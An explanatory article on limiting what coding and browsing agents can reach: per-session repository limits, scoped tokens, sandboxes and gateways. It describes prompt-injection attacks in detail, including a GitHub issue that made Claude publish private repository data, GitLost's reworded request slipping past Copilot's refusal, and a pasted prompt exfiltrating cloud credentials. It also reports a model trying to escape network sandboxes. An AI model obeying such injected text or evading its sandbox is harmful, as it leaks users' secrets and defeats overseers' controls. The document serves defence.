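# Workspace isolation for coding and browsing agents: one repository per session, separate browser profiles, and enforcement at a gateway

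## What can a hijacked agent reach, and why does that set the damage?

Workspace isolation limits which files, accounts and network addresses an AI agent can use while it works on a task. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools, such as a command shell, a web browser or an online service, to carry out a user's request. Coding and browsing agents have to read text written by strangers, and they act with their user's access. If a stranger's text hijacks the agent, the damage depends on what the agent can reach. Three measures reduce that reach: giving each code repository its own session, keeping risky browsing in a separate browser profile, and placing a gateway between the agent and the services it uses, where software can check the traffic.

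Suppose a developer types "look at the open issues" into a coding agent. The project is on GitHub, a site that hosts code in repositories, each holding one project's files and their history. An issue is a bug report or a request, and almost anyone with an account can post one on a public repository. The developer's request starts a session, which is one run of the agent with one continuous context. The context is all the text the model has when it chooses its next action. At the start, it contains the vendor's standing instructions, a list of tools and the developer's request.

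The model responds by writing a call to a tool that lists issues. That tool belongs to an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. The server sends GitHub an access token, a credential that lets its holder act on a service within stated limits, and returns the text of the issues. The software around the model adds that text to the context, and the model chooses its next step, such as opening a file, drafting a fix or reporting back.

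Now suppose one issue contains instructions for any agent that reads it. Text that makes an agent follow someone else's instructions this way is a prompt injection. Simon Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a demonstration in which almost exactly this request led an agent to publish the names of its user's private repositories.

### Why the model cannot sort instructions from data

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he chose the name because both attacks mix trusted and untrusted material. Programs can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

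Language models have no equivalent. The vendor's instructions, the developer's request and the stranger's issue all become one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and the model computes its next action from the whole sequence. Vendors mark which text came from the user and which from a tool, and they train the model to treat the two differently. But the marks are themselves tokens, and training produces a strong tendency to follow them without guaranteeing that the model always will.

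Better training does not obviously remove another difficulty, which is that users often want an agent to act on a stranger's text. For example, an issue may give instructions for reproducing a bug, and a useful agent follows them. The model therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and an attacker can write instructions that seem to. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the best results to date, but also notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

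### What a leak needs

According to Willison, an injection can lead to exfiltration (sending private data to a place an attacker can read) only when three conditions are met: the agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

The developer's request meets all of them through a single MCP server. The access token covers the developer's private repositories as well as the public one, the issues are untrusted content, and the agent can open a pull request (a proposed code change), which anyone can read on a public repository.

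The theft requires access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out, so removing any one of these prevents it. If the agent's token covers only the public repository, a hijacked agent can publish only what was already public. If only the developer's own team can write anything the agent reads, the attacker can't plant the text. And if the agent can neither write to GitHub nor contact any outside address, whatever it collects stays in the context until the session ends.

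Some of these conditions are harder to remove than others. An agent often has to read strangers' text to do its job. It is also hard to list every way data can leave, because any tool that makes a web request, loads an image or shows the user a link to click can carry it away. Willison lists successful attacks on more than a dozen products from 2023 to 2025 and says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. A vendor can do this for its own product, but not for a user who has connected an email server, a GitHub server and a browser to the same agent. For that user, the easiest condition to change is often what private data the agent can reach.

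Theft is only part of the possible damage. An agent with permission to delete files or merge code can do harm by following a bad instruction, even if it has no outside channel. The blast radius is a wider measure that covers everything a hijacked or mistaken session could read, change or send.

### How likely an injection is to work

Anthropic's May 2026 engineering post, *How we contain Claude across products*, divides an agent's risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Anthropic says safeguards and training have steadily lowered the chance, while the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and receive more access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but it now grants such access routinely.

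The chance of a hijack has fallen. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI models by attacking them, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In its May post, Anthropic put the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 at roughly 0.1% for single attempts and around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to what the model does. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document it published with that model in July 2026, uses a newer Gray Swan test of 1,130 attacks. Single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time.

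Small rates add up, though. If each exposure to an attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* exposures succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 1,000, this is about 63%. A model ten times as robust lowers it to about 10%, but if the user then lets the agent read ten times as much, it rises back to about 63%.

Independence is a strong assumption. As a rough check against the published figures, the last column below applies the formula to each model's single-attempt rate.

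| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Agent Red Teaming benchmark | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | about 10% |
| Claude Opus 5, Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

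The formula overestimates every time, though for Opus 4.7 rounding could account for the gap. This is probably because successes cluster, with many attacks working in some situations and none in others. A coding test in the Anthropic card is consistent with this. The attacker had 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of all attempts succeeded. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would have broken about 27 of them, but it broke 13. The 63% is therefore too high for an agent that repeatedly reads the same kind of text in a situation it handles well. It is more accurate for an agent that reads varied material, where any new page might be one it handles badly.

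The choice of model matters at least as much as the arithmetic. Gray Swan publishes results for many developers' models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. When the tracker launched in December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest injection rate, 2.3% within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, 94.3%. These figures come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relayed them from TechCrunch. They may not be comparable with the July numbers, because the tracker's change log refers to a version 2.0 of the injection benchmark.

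### Why a benchmark rate is not a field rate

Some features of the tests make agents look worse than they would in real use. Anthropic points out that the attacker in its adaptive tests optimises directly against the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually does not know how the target has set up the agent, and every failed attempt adds to the risk of detection. The value of *n* is also much smaller than the number of pages an agent reads, because most pages contain no attack, though the agent's user cannot know how much smaller.

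Other features of the test make the model look more resistant than it is. A fixed set of attacks contains only known tricks, which developers train against. Anthropic has dropped the benchmark behind the 0.1% figure because its models had been at or near the top score for several releases. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) likewise reports that the company's latest models have saturated the common robustness tests.

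A larger set of test attacks doesn't guarantee better protection either. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH, who ran two automated attack tools against the same small model and then retrained it separately on each tool's successful attacks. One tool had found 7,132 and the other 4,282. The version trained on the larger set was weaker. At its worst, new attacks hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other version. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the tools' tendency to keep rewording a trick that works. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the team chose tasks it knew to be weak, but the same pattern appeared in three of its four set-ups.

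The attack success rate against the team's own hardened agents depended heavily on the attacker. Ready-made attacks succeeded on less than half a percent of attempts on a public test bed. Attackers that rewrote their text over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks. Because no single injection rate describes these agents, putting a vendor's figure into the formula above gives only a rough guide to scale.

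### Why asking the user does not close the gap

An agent can be made to ask before it does anything risky, but this safeguard depends on users paying attention to each request. At launch, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could read freely but needed approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network. Users approved roughly 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data, and the company says they paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

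Most of what an agent proposes is harmless, and a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of it, so the 93% approval rate does not prove carelessness. A better measure would be the share of *harmful* requests that users approve, which the telemetry figure does not separate out. But even an attentive user has little basis for spotting a harmful request. In the GitHub example, the harmful step is a pull request, which a developer who has asked about open issues half expects to see.

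Anthropic has since moved much of this work to auto mode, in which a classifier, a second model, approves or blocks commands. Auto mode spares users many interruptions, but it wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. Willison noted in 2026, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, that auto mode is now the default in Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

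### What a boundary limits

Prompt injection is only one way for a session to go wrong. Anthropic names three sources of harm: users who misuse the agent through malice or carelessness, models that take harmful actions nobody asked for, and outside attackers. A filter that looks for injected text addresses only some outside attackers.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee and persuaded them to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up instructions, but it also asked Claude to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user had entered the prompt, an injection filter had nothing to detect. Keeping the credentials file out of the session's reach would have stopped the theft, and so would egress control, which restricts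 the outside addresses a session may send data to.

Models also misbehave without any attacker. According to Anthropic's system card, internal monitoring found Opus 5 trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. In one case, an early version of the model tried to reach the web from inside a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on what a program can read, write and contact. It used a trick that had worked in some environments during an earlier model's training, but the request failed because this sandbox did not have the same vulnerability.

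A boundary works the same way whatever caused the bad action, which is a great advantage over defences that have to recognise bad actions. But everything inside the boundary remains exposed, so a hijacked session that can reach only one folder can still ruin that folder.

A good boundary follows the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, gives the classic statement that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. An agent asked to "look at the open issues" needs permission only to read the issues and code of one repository. A token that also opens all of its owner's private projects violates the principle, even if no one attacks the agent.

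The other idea, about enforcement, is the reference monitor, which James Anderson described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. Every access must pass through it, nobody may be able to bypass it or tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to check that it works. A language model's judgement fails this standard badly, because an attacker's text can sway it and nobody can verify billions of parameters. A tired user clicking "allow" is not much better. A narrow access token comes much closer, because GitHub checks it on every request on its own servers, where no text in the agent's context can change the result.

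## How does one repository per session stop leaks between repositories?

If a session can open only one repository, it can't copy anything from a private repository into a public one. Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for AI agents, proposed this limit in May 2025. It published the proposal with the attack that motivated it, the same demonstration that Willison described.

### The attack

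Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant used a demonstration GitHub account with one public repository (pacman, a simple Pac-Man game) and several private ones that held personal projects and sensitive details about the account's owner. They connected GitHub's official MCP server to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, and ran it with Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model.

The attacker only posted one issue on pacman, which any GitHub user could have done. As Willison quotes it, the issue complained that the project's author lacked recognition and asked for a chapter about the author, based on the README (the introductory file) of each of the author's repositories. When the owner asked Claude to look at pacman's open issues, Claude came to the malicious issue, read the private repositories and opened a pull request on pacman with what it had found. Anyone could then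 read the names of private repositories, the owner's salary and the owner's plan to move to South America.

By default, Claude Desktop requires users to confirm each tool call, but Milanta and Beurer-Kellner note that many users switch to "always allow". They also say many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss the attack.

They argue that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching its server, because the server's code has no flaw. The server returned issues the owner had asked for, read files the owner was entitled to read, and opened a pull request the owner was entitled to open. The harm came from how the agent combined these actions. The argument is right about bug fixes but slightly overstated, because GitHub's server receives every GitHub call the agent makes through it and could compare the repositories those calls name. But it can't determine which repository the user had in mind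 or monitor what the agent does with a browser or an email server.

The company reported this single demonstration itself, gave no success rate, and sells the remedy. Still, one success shows that a leak by this route is possible.

### The rule, line by line

Invariant wrote its rule in Guardrails, the company's language for policies on tool calls. A gateway can check each call against it. The rule raises an error when all of these conditions hold:

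1. The session contains an earlier tool call and a later one.
2. The earlier call uses a tool from a list of repository actions.
3. The later call uses a tool from the same list.
4. The two calls name different repositories or different owners.

Identifying a repository requires its owner as well as its name, because repository names are unique only within one account. A fork, a copy of someone else's repository under one's own account, normally keeps the original's name, so only the owner distinguishes the two.

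The rule blocks any repository call whose owner or name differs from those in the session's first repository call. The user doesn't have to configure anything or say which repositories are private.

Here is the pacman attack with the rule in force:

| Step in the attack | Repository named in the call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List the open issues | pacman | Allowed, and the session is now limited to pacman |
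| Read the malicious issue | pacman | Allowed |
| Look up the owner's other repositories | None | Depends on the list of repository actions |
| **Read a private repository's README** | **A private repository** | **Refused** |
| Open a pull request | pacman | Allowed, but without the private files' contents |

In this version, Claude still follows the instructions injected in the issue and asks for the private file. A check that compares two names then refuses the request, and no text in the issue can influence that comparison.

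The lookup in the middle of the table may get past the rule. Invariant's post gives only a placeholder for the list of repository actions, so it's unclear whether the rule covers account-wide searches. PolicyLayer, a vendor that catalogues MCP servers, lists a code-search tool on a third-party GitHub server that can search all of GitHub or a single repository. If the list omits a tool like this, the rule won't apply to its searches. The results could then bring private repository names and fragments of private code into the context, and the hijacked session could publish them in pacman.

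If the list includes the tool, the outcome depends on how the policy software compares a missing repository name with a real one. A safer rule would refuse any GitHub call that doesn't include a repository name, or add the session's repository to the search before passing it on. Whoever installs the rule can test this in a minute by opening one repository and asking the agent to search the whole account.

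The policy may also count a refused call as an earlier call, which is worth testing. If it does, one attempt to open a private repository would make every later call to pacman a mismatch too. No data would leak, but an attacker could freeze the session with a single issue. Invariant's post reports no trial of the policy, so the case for it is based only on reading the rule.

### How many combinations the rule removes

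Take a developer with 3 public and 12 private repositories, and a token that covers them all. An attacker can write in any of the public repositories, and each private one holds something worth stealing. An unrestricted session therefore holds

3 × 12 = 36

pairs of attacker-writable source and secret. Because the numbers multiply, one more public repository adds another 12 pairs. Under the rule, a session contains either one public repository or one private one, so no pair across repositories remains. The only pairs left are those inside a single repository, such as a public project whose automated jobs use a secret key.

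The rule also blocks a lot of harmless work. Fifteen repositories form 105 pairs, and the rule forbids all of them. Invariant's attack needs one of the 36 pairs that join a public repository to a private one. Of the other pairs, 66 join two private repositories and 3 join two public ones.

Some of the other 69 combinations are also unsafe. A contractor may keep two clients' code in separate private repositories, and an issue on one public project could lead an agent to damage another. But for a developer who owns all fifteen repositories, most of the 66 private combinations are needed for ordinary work, such as changing a library together with the program that uses it. A gateway that labels data as public or private could allow such work, but someone would have to keep the labels correct.

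### The Chinese Wall

Banks and consultancies have a much older version of this rule. In 1989 David Brewer and Michael Nash described the Chinese Wall policy, which sorts companies into conflict-of-interest classes and lets a consultant open the files of only one company in each class. Sandhu's *The Chinese Wall Lattice* gives the example of banks A and B in one class and oil companies X and Y in another. A consultant may start with either bank, but after opening A's files can't open B's and can still choose between X and Y. Sandhu describes the policy as a mixture of free choice and mandatory control.

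For an agent, the session corresponds to the consultant and each repository to a company's files. Invariant's rule puts all repositories in one conflict class. Classes can't express the seemingly less wasteful rule that only public and private repositories conflict, because each repository can belong to only one class. If pacman conflicts with two private repositories, all three must be in the same class, so the two private ones also conflict with each other. Applying this to all 36 public-private pairs puts the fifteen repositories in a single class, which is Invariant's rule. Allowing the 66 private combinations requires recording conflicts pair by pair instead of using classes.

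The rule is also easier on developers than Brewer and Nash's original rule was on consultants. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, argued that their model was too strict because it treated a person and the programs working for that person as the same thing. A consultant can't forget A's files after reading them, but a session's context disappears when the session ends, so the developer can open a different repository in a new one.

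Brewer and Nash also restricted writing, to prevent indirect leaks. Suppose one consultant advises bank A and client X, and a colleague advises bank B and client X. If the first consultant copies A's figures into X's files, the colleague can read them there and pass them to B, even though neither consultant has opened both banks' files. The restriction was severe. According to Kessler's *On the Chinese Wall Model* (1992), the original model let a user gain write access to only one object, and only early on.

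Limiting each session to one repository prevents most leaks between repositories because the agent reads and writes only in that repository. The indirect leak returns if two sessions share anything else, such as a memory feature that carries notes from one session to the next, or files and keys on the developer's machine.

### A token for one repository

A simpler way to get a similar result is to limit the access token. GitHub lets users restrict fine-grained tokens to selected repositories. A Hacker News commenter on Willison's post correctly argued that such a token would have stopped Invariant's attack, which depended on the agent having access to the whole account. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner accept that tokens offer some protection but say their rigid limits often get in the agent's way.

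The token fixes the limit before the session starts, whereas Invariant's rule fixes it at the first repository call. This matters when the user starts with the wrong repository. Suppose a developer wants to sort pacman's issues but first asks about a private repository called billing. Invariant's rule then limits the session to billing, so the agent can't read pacman's issues. The developer has to start a new session, which is inconvenient but safe.

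If the developer instead selects billing by mistake when creating the token, the agent can't write to pacman until someone changes the token. It can still read pacman's issues because GitHub's fine-grained tokens include read access to public repositories. The session then has a stranger's text and billing's private files in the same context. The agent can't post the files on pacman, but it could send them elsewhere if it had web access or an email server.

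The rule also has a weakness, because it always allows the first repository call. If an agent reads a hostile web page or email before it opens any repository, the attacker can choose that first repository. A token for pacman alone would have blocked access to billing. So the two limits work well together, with a token that covers only the few repositories a developer wants the agent to use and a run-time rule that allows one of them per session.

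Fine-grained tokens can be confusing because the MCP server can't detect at the start what they permit, according to *GitHub Copilot Personal Access Token Permissions for MCP*, a guide from the vendor Fast.io. The agent therefore still sees every tool in its list and discovers the limit only when GitHub returns an error. Some calls fail as a result, but the limit still holds.

### How GitHub limits its own agents

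GitHub's agents now start with access to one repository. Copilot cloud agent turns an issue assigned by a user into a pull request. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, it can change only the repository that contains the issue, and by default its context covers only that repository. Users can widen the context by connecting MCP servers, which recreates the situation that Invariant exploited.

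GitHub Agentic Workflows, released in February 2026, are more flexible. A team describes a job in plain language, and an agent does it whenever a chosen event occurs, such as someone opening an issue. GitHub automatically supplies a token for each run. According to GitHub's documentation, the token can read and write in the current repository but can't access others.

In February the built-in token couldn't sign in to the Copilot model service, which gave teams a reason to store a personal token as well. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced in June that the built-in token was enough. A team that switches has one fewer long-lived credential that could leak.

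A separate setting, allowed-repos, limits which repositories the agent's GitHub tools may access. According to GitHub's documentation, the default is every repository the token can reach. This is harmless with the built-in token. But if a team supplies a broader token, perhaps so that one workflow can read another project, the agent can access every repository that token covers unless the team also changes the setting. Aident AI's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* recommends the value "current". GitHub's May 2026 documentation doesn't list that value, but the setting does accept the repository's full name.

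### GitLost

On 6 July 2026 the security firm Noma published an attack on a workflow with this kind of excess access. *GitLost*, by Sasi Levi, describes how Noma had set up the workflow. It started whenever an issue was assigned, read the issue's title and text, and could post a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

In a public repository, Noma's researchers posted an issue that looked like a routine request from a colleague. An automation assigned the issue, and the workflow started. The agent fetched the README files of a public and a private repository and posted both in a public comment. The attack required no account in the organisation or stolen password. GitHub had built in protections against such requests. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that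 Copilot refused the instruction when it stood alone but accepted it after a small change of wording. Noma ran the test on its own repositories, so it shows a possible leak rather than an actual theft.

This workflow leaked data because it took input from anyone on the internet, could read across the organisation and published its output. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, an article on DevOps.com, Levi describes a mismatch between where an agent's permissions lie and where its inputs come from. Since the built-in token can't open other private repositories, someone must have given the workflow a broader credential. Making the agent read-only would not have helped. MCP.Directory's *GitLost* says GitHub's MCP server was already running in read-only mode, and the leak needed only a read and a comment.

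Invariant's rule would have stopped GitLost only by luck, depending on which repository the agent opened first. In the pacman attack, the agent fetched the malicious issue with a repository call, which tied the session to pacman. In GitLost, the issue arrived with the event that started the workflow, before the agent had called anything. If the agent opened the public README first, the rule would have refused the private one. But if the issue had asked only for the private file, that file's repository would have become the session's first, and the rule would have allowed it. Counting the repository that triggered the session as its first access would fix this. GitHub also handles comments from these workflows in a separate job, so a gateway that monitors the agent's MCP calls might miss them.

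It is unclear how GitHub responded. On 8 July, The Next Web's *GitLost* reported that GitHub had not answered questions from The Register or added Noma's proposed warning about sharing keys between repositories to its documentation. Callahan writes in *GitLost*, a later account on the news site Forkast, that GitHub did update its documentation but issued no security advisory or public statement. These accounts could both be true if GitHub made the update after 8 July.

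The GitLost leak has a simple remedy in the workflow's settings. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that Noma's own advice includes cutting agents' permissions to the minimum and restricting what they can post publicly. The Next Web calls GitLost a flaw with no code fix, but that description applies to prompt injection in general.

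GitHub also has a filter that keeps text by untrusted authors away from the agent. Aident AI says that in public repositories the filter now admits only content that meets GitHub's approval rules, such as issues by owners and collaborators, unless the team changes the setting. The limit on repositories matters most in workflows that have to lower this setting, such as one that sorts bug reports from newcomers.

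### What can still go wrong inside one repository

A public repository can also hold secrets. Its automated jobs often use keys that publish releases or log in to a cloud service, and a hijacked agent in the same job may be able to read them. If each of the developer's 3 public repositories has two such keys, six pairs of attacker-writable text and secret remain after the one-repository rule has removed the other 36. Any one session contains only two of those six pairs, but a stolen release key can do more harm than a leaked private README.

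Researchers have found leaks of this kind in two products. Microsoft (2026) described a vulnerability in Claude Code's integration with GitHub's automation system. An attacker who could influence the agent might use the vulnerability to steer the agent to sensitive files on the machine running the job.

The other case involved Codespaces, GitHub's online development environments. When a user opened one from an issue, Copilot automatically received the issue's text as a prompt. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) reports that a malicious issue could make Copilot send out the environment's access token, which an attacker could use to take over the repository. Orca Security found the flaw, and Microsoft has since patched it. A limit of one repository would not have stopped either attack, because the hostile text and the secret were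 in the same workspace. The remedy is to keep credentials out of any job where an agent reads text from strangers, or to add egress control.

An agent working in a private repository can also read text written by strangers, such as a customer's email pasted into an issue or the documentation of an outside library. The attacker still needs a way to get the data out, and a comment in a private repository reaches only people who already have access. Egress control therefore matters more in a private repository than the choice of repository.

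The rule also doesn't protect the repository the session is working on. A hijacked agent with write access to pacman can change code that other people download, close genuine bug reports or delete branches (parallel versions of the code). Narrower write permissions reduce this damage. GitHub lets Copilot's coding agent create and push only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/", and the repository's usual checks still apply to them. The agent opens one pull request per task, where its changes normally wait for a person to review them. An attacker can still use the agent to propose a harmful change that looks like the agent's ordinary work.

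## How is a coding session confined on a developer's machine?

A token for one repository limits what an agent can do on GitHub's servers, but a coding agent also has a shell on the developer's computer. If the developer keeps all fifteen repositories in one folder, a hijacked session working on pacman can read the private billing project's README with `cat ../billing/README.md`. The command makes no call to GitHub, so neither the token nor Invariant's rule can block it.

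Starting the agent inside the pacman folder doesn't prevent this. The shell starts in that folder but can access any file the developer can, because every program the agent starts runs under the developer's account. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs with a real user's permissions, according to David Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Its sandbox is meant to limit those permissions.

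On an ordinary developer's machine, an unconfined shell can reach:

- the other repositories on the disk, including work the developer has never uploaded
- SSH keys, which log in to servers and to GitHub, and key files for cloud services
- command-line clients the developer has already logged in to, such as GitHub's `gh`
- environment variables, where many tools expect to find a token
- services running on the machine, such as a test database or Docker, a program that runs containers

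Developers can easily overlook the logged-in `gh` client. Even if the agent's GitHub server has a token for only the pacman repository, the agent can still run `gh repo list` with the developer's full login.

### Why files, network and credentials each need a limit

Anthropic argues that limits on files and limits on the network depend on each other. If a session can contact any address, it can send out anything it can read. If it can write anywhere on the disk, it can undo the network limit. For example, it could add a line to the developer's terminal configuration file, and that line would run outside the sandbox the next time the developer opened a terminal window.

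Credentials need their own limit because a session must be able to reach some hosts, such as GitHub when the agent pushes code. If the agent holds a token for the whole account, it can fetch the billing repository from GitHub and publish it in a pull request on the pacman repository, without opening a forbidden file or contacting a forbidden address. Restricting the token to pacman prevents this, but it doesn't protect the copy of billing on the developer's disk.

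Each limit also has to hold when a program ignores it. Wiesen's team learned this from their first Windows prototype, which tried to block network access by setting environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address. Most developer tools use those variables, but any program can bypass them by opening its own connection, so Wiesen calls the protection "advisory". The team's current design runs commands under a separate Windows account and uses the system firewall to block all outgoing traffic from that account.

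On Linux, Claude Code runs a sandboxed command in a network namespace, a private set of network connections, with no direct link to the outside. On macOS, the operating system blocks the command's outside connections. On both systems, the command can reach outside hosts only through a proxy, a relay program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox and that checks each requested host against a list.

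The safest way to handle credentials is to let a session use a key without being able to read it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can "mask" a token by giving commands a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real token when a request leaves for an approved host. The placeholder is useless to an attacker if a hijacked session leaks it, but the session can still misuse the real token through the proxy while it runs. Masking requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic. On macOS, masking doesn't work for credential files, so Claude Code blocks access to them instead.

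### From folders to virtual machines

A separate folder for each task keeps work tidy but does not restrict what an agent can access. Developers who run several agents at once often use git worktrees, which are extra working folders attached to one clone (a local copy of a repository). Two agents can then edit two branches without overwriting each other's files.

All worktrees of a clone share its history and branches, so they are unsuitable as a security boundary. When a Claude Code session runs in a worktree, the sandbox has to let it write to the main clone's shared `.git` directory, because `git commit` writes there. The sandbox blocks writes only to the settings file and the hooks there, which are scripts that git runs automatically. A hijacked session in one worktree could therefore delete a branch that another session is using. A fresh clone from GitHub avoids this problem because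 it has its own `.git` directory.

An operating-system sandbox enforces limits through the kernel, the core program that controls access to files and devices. The kernel applies a set of rules to a command and to every program that command starts. On macOS, this sandbox is called Seatbelt. Apple has marked its command-line tool as legacy, but *Aegis OS* (2026), a paper on a runtime for coding agents, says Claude Code and Codex still rely on it because Apple's alternatives require special privileges or add the overhead of a full virtual machine.

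On Linux, many agents use bubblewrap, which gives a program its own view of the file system. *Aegis OS* uses it to put an empty directory in place of the user's home and then adds back only the programming tools the agent needs. Landlock, another Linux mechanism, attaches rules about files and network ports directly to a process. *Sandlock* (2026) combines Landlock with seccomp, which filters the requests a program makes to the kernel. *Sandlock* criticises launchers such as bubblewrap for having no rules about hosts or web requests; Claude Code uses a proxy to add such rules.

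A container gives programs their own files and process list but shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel as well. According to the University of Cambridge's guide to Docker's sandboxes, programs have escaped from containers through flaws in the shared kernel, whereas a program in a virtual machine must first break through hardware-enforced separation. gVisor, a Google project, offers an intermediate option. It runs a container on a substitute kernel, which handles the program's requests before they reach the host's kernel.

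This ranking matters most against code that attacks the kernel. A prompt injection usually doesn't need to do that, because it only has to get the agent to read a file the session can already open. The choice of what to mount (make visible inside) then matters more than the type of isolation. A virtual machine with the developer's whole home directory mounted protects billing less well than a Seatbelt profile that hides it. Containers have a practical advantage because they start with none of the host's files, and the user adds what the task needs. The shell sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex start with nearly the whole disk readable, so the user has to restrict access.

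A coding session can run in a disposable cloud environment instead of on the developer's machine. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes sessions that run in a virtual machine on Anthropic's infrastructure. A proxy outside the virtual machine holds the user's GitHub token and issues narrower credentials for use inside it, and Anthropic shuts the machine down when the session ends. GitHub offers similar temporary Linux environments for Copilot. These environments don't contain the developer's SSH keys or neighbouring projects, but they also lack the local database and other tools that some tasks need.

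### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic's May 2026 post describes how the company chose among these mechanisms for three products.

The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container mounts nothing from the user's computer, and its files last only for the session. Anthropic calls the possible damage minimal, but the agent can't work on a local project.

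Claude Code runs on the developer's machine and sandboxes commands with Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Commands can read most files, write only inside the workspace, and use the network only where someone has allowed it. Credentials stay where the developer keeps them, and by default commands can read them. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. That figure measures convenience, and Anthropic gives no figure for attacks stopped. Fewer prompts could still help security indirectly if developers read the remaining ones more carefully.

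The third product, Claude Cowork, does general office work for people who may not be able to judge a shell command. Its first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, which mounted the folder the user had selected and a `.claude` settings folder. Nothing else on the computer was visible from inside the virtual machine. The user's credentials stayed in the computer's keychain, its encrypted password store. The virtual machine received a limited token for that session, which Anthropic could revoke separately. Users can mount a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

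In this first version, nothing outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. Claude Code has a process outside its sandbox that decides for each command whether to apply the limits, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can get a command past it.

Anthropic later moved Cowork's agent loop (the program that passes messages between the model and its tools) out of the virtual machine because any failure at start-up had made the whole product unusable. It says the change had minimal security impact, since the virtual machine still confines the code the agent runs. It also moved local MCP servers outside and now treats them like any other software the user installs. The second change matters more for users with several servers installed, because a hijacked agent can call those servers, which run with the user's own access.

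Isolation also hid Cowork's activity from the security software that companies use to monitor employees' computers for attacks. This software can detect only a single process, not what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't live monitoring.

### What the common agents allow by default

The word "sandbox" in a product's feature list gives little information about what a session can read. The table shows the documented defaults for shell commands in four coding agents as of late 2026. Three of the agents have their sandbox off by default, so for those the table shows the limits that apply once the user turns it on.

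| Agent | Sandbox on at first? | Can read | Can write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Nearly the whole computer, including credential files | Working folder, a temporary folder, added folders | New hosts need approval |
| Codex | Yes | Files almost anywhere | Workspace and temporary folders | Off |
| Gemini CLI (macOS Seatbelt) | No | Files broadly | Project folder | Open |
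| GitHub Copilot | No | Restricted, adjustable | Restricted, adjustable | Restricted, adjustable |

Copilot's local sandbox is the newest; GitHub (2026) released it as a public preview in June. It covers the shell commands that Copilot starts. Users turn it on with `/sandbox enable` and adjust its credential, file and network settings in separate tabs.

In Gemini CLI, the container sandbox mounts only the project folder, but the default Seatbelt profile on macOS allows broad file reads and open network access. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* could therefore mislead readers when it says that the sandbox can access only the current project by default. Google also documents a separate sandbox for individual tools and a setting to turn it off, so some commands may be confined even when the user hasn't enabled the main sandbox.

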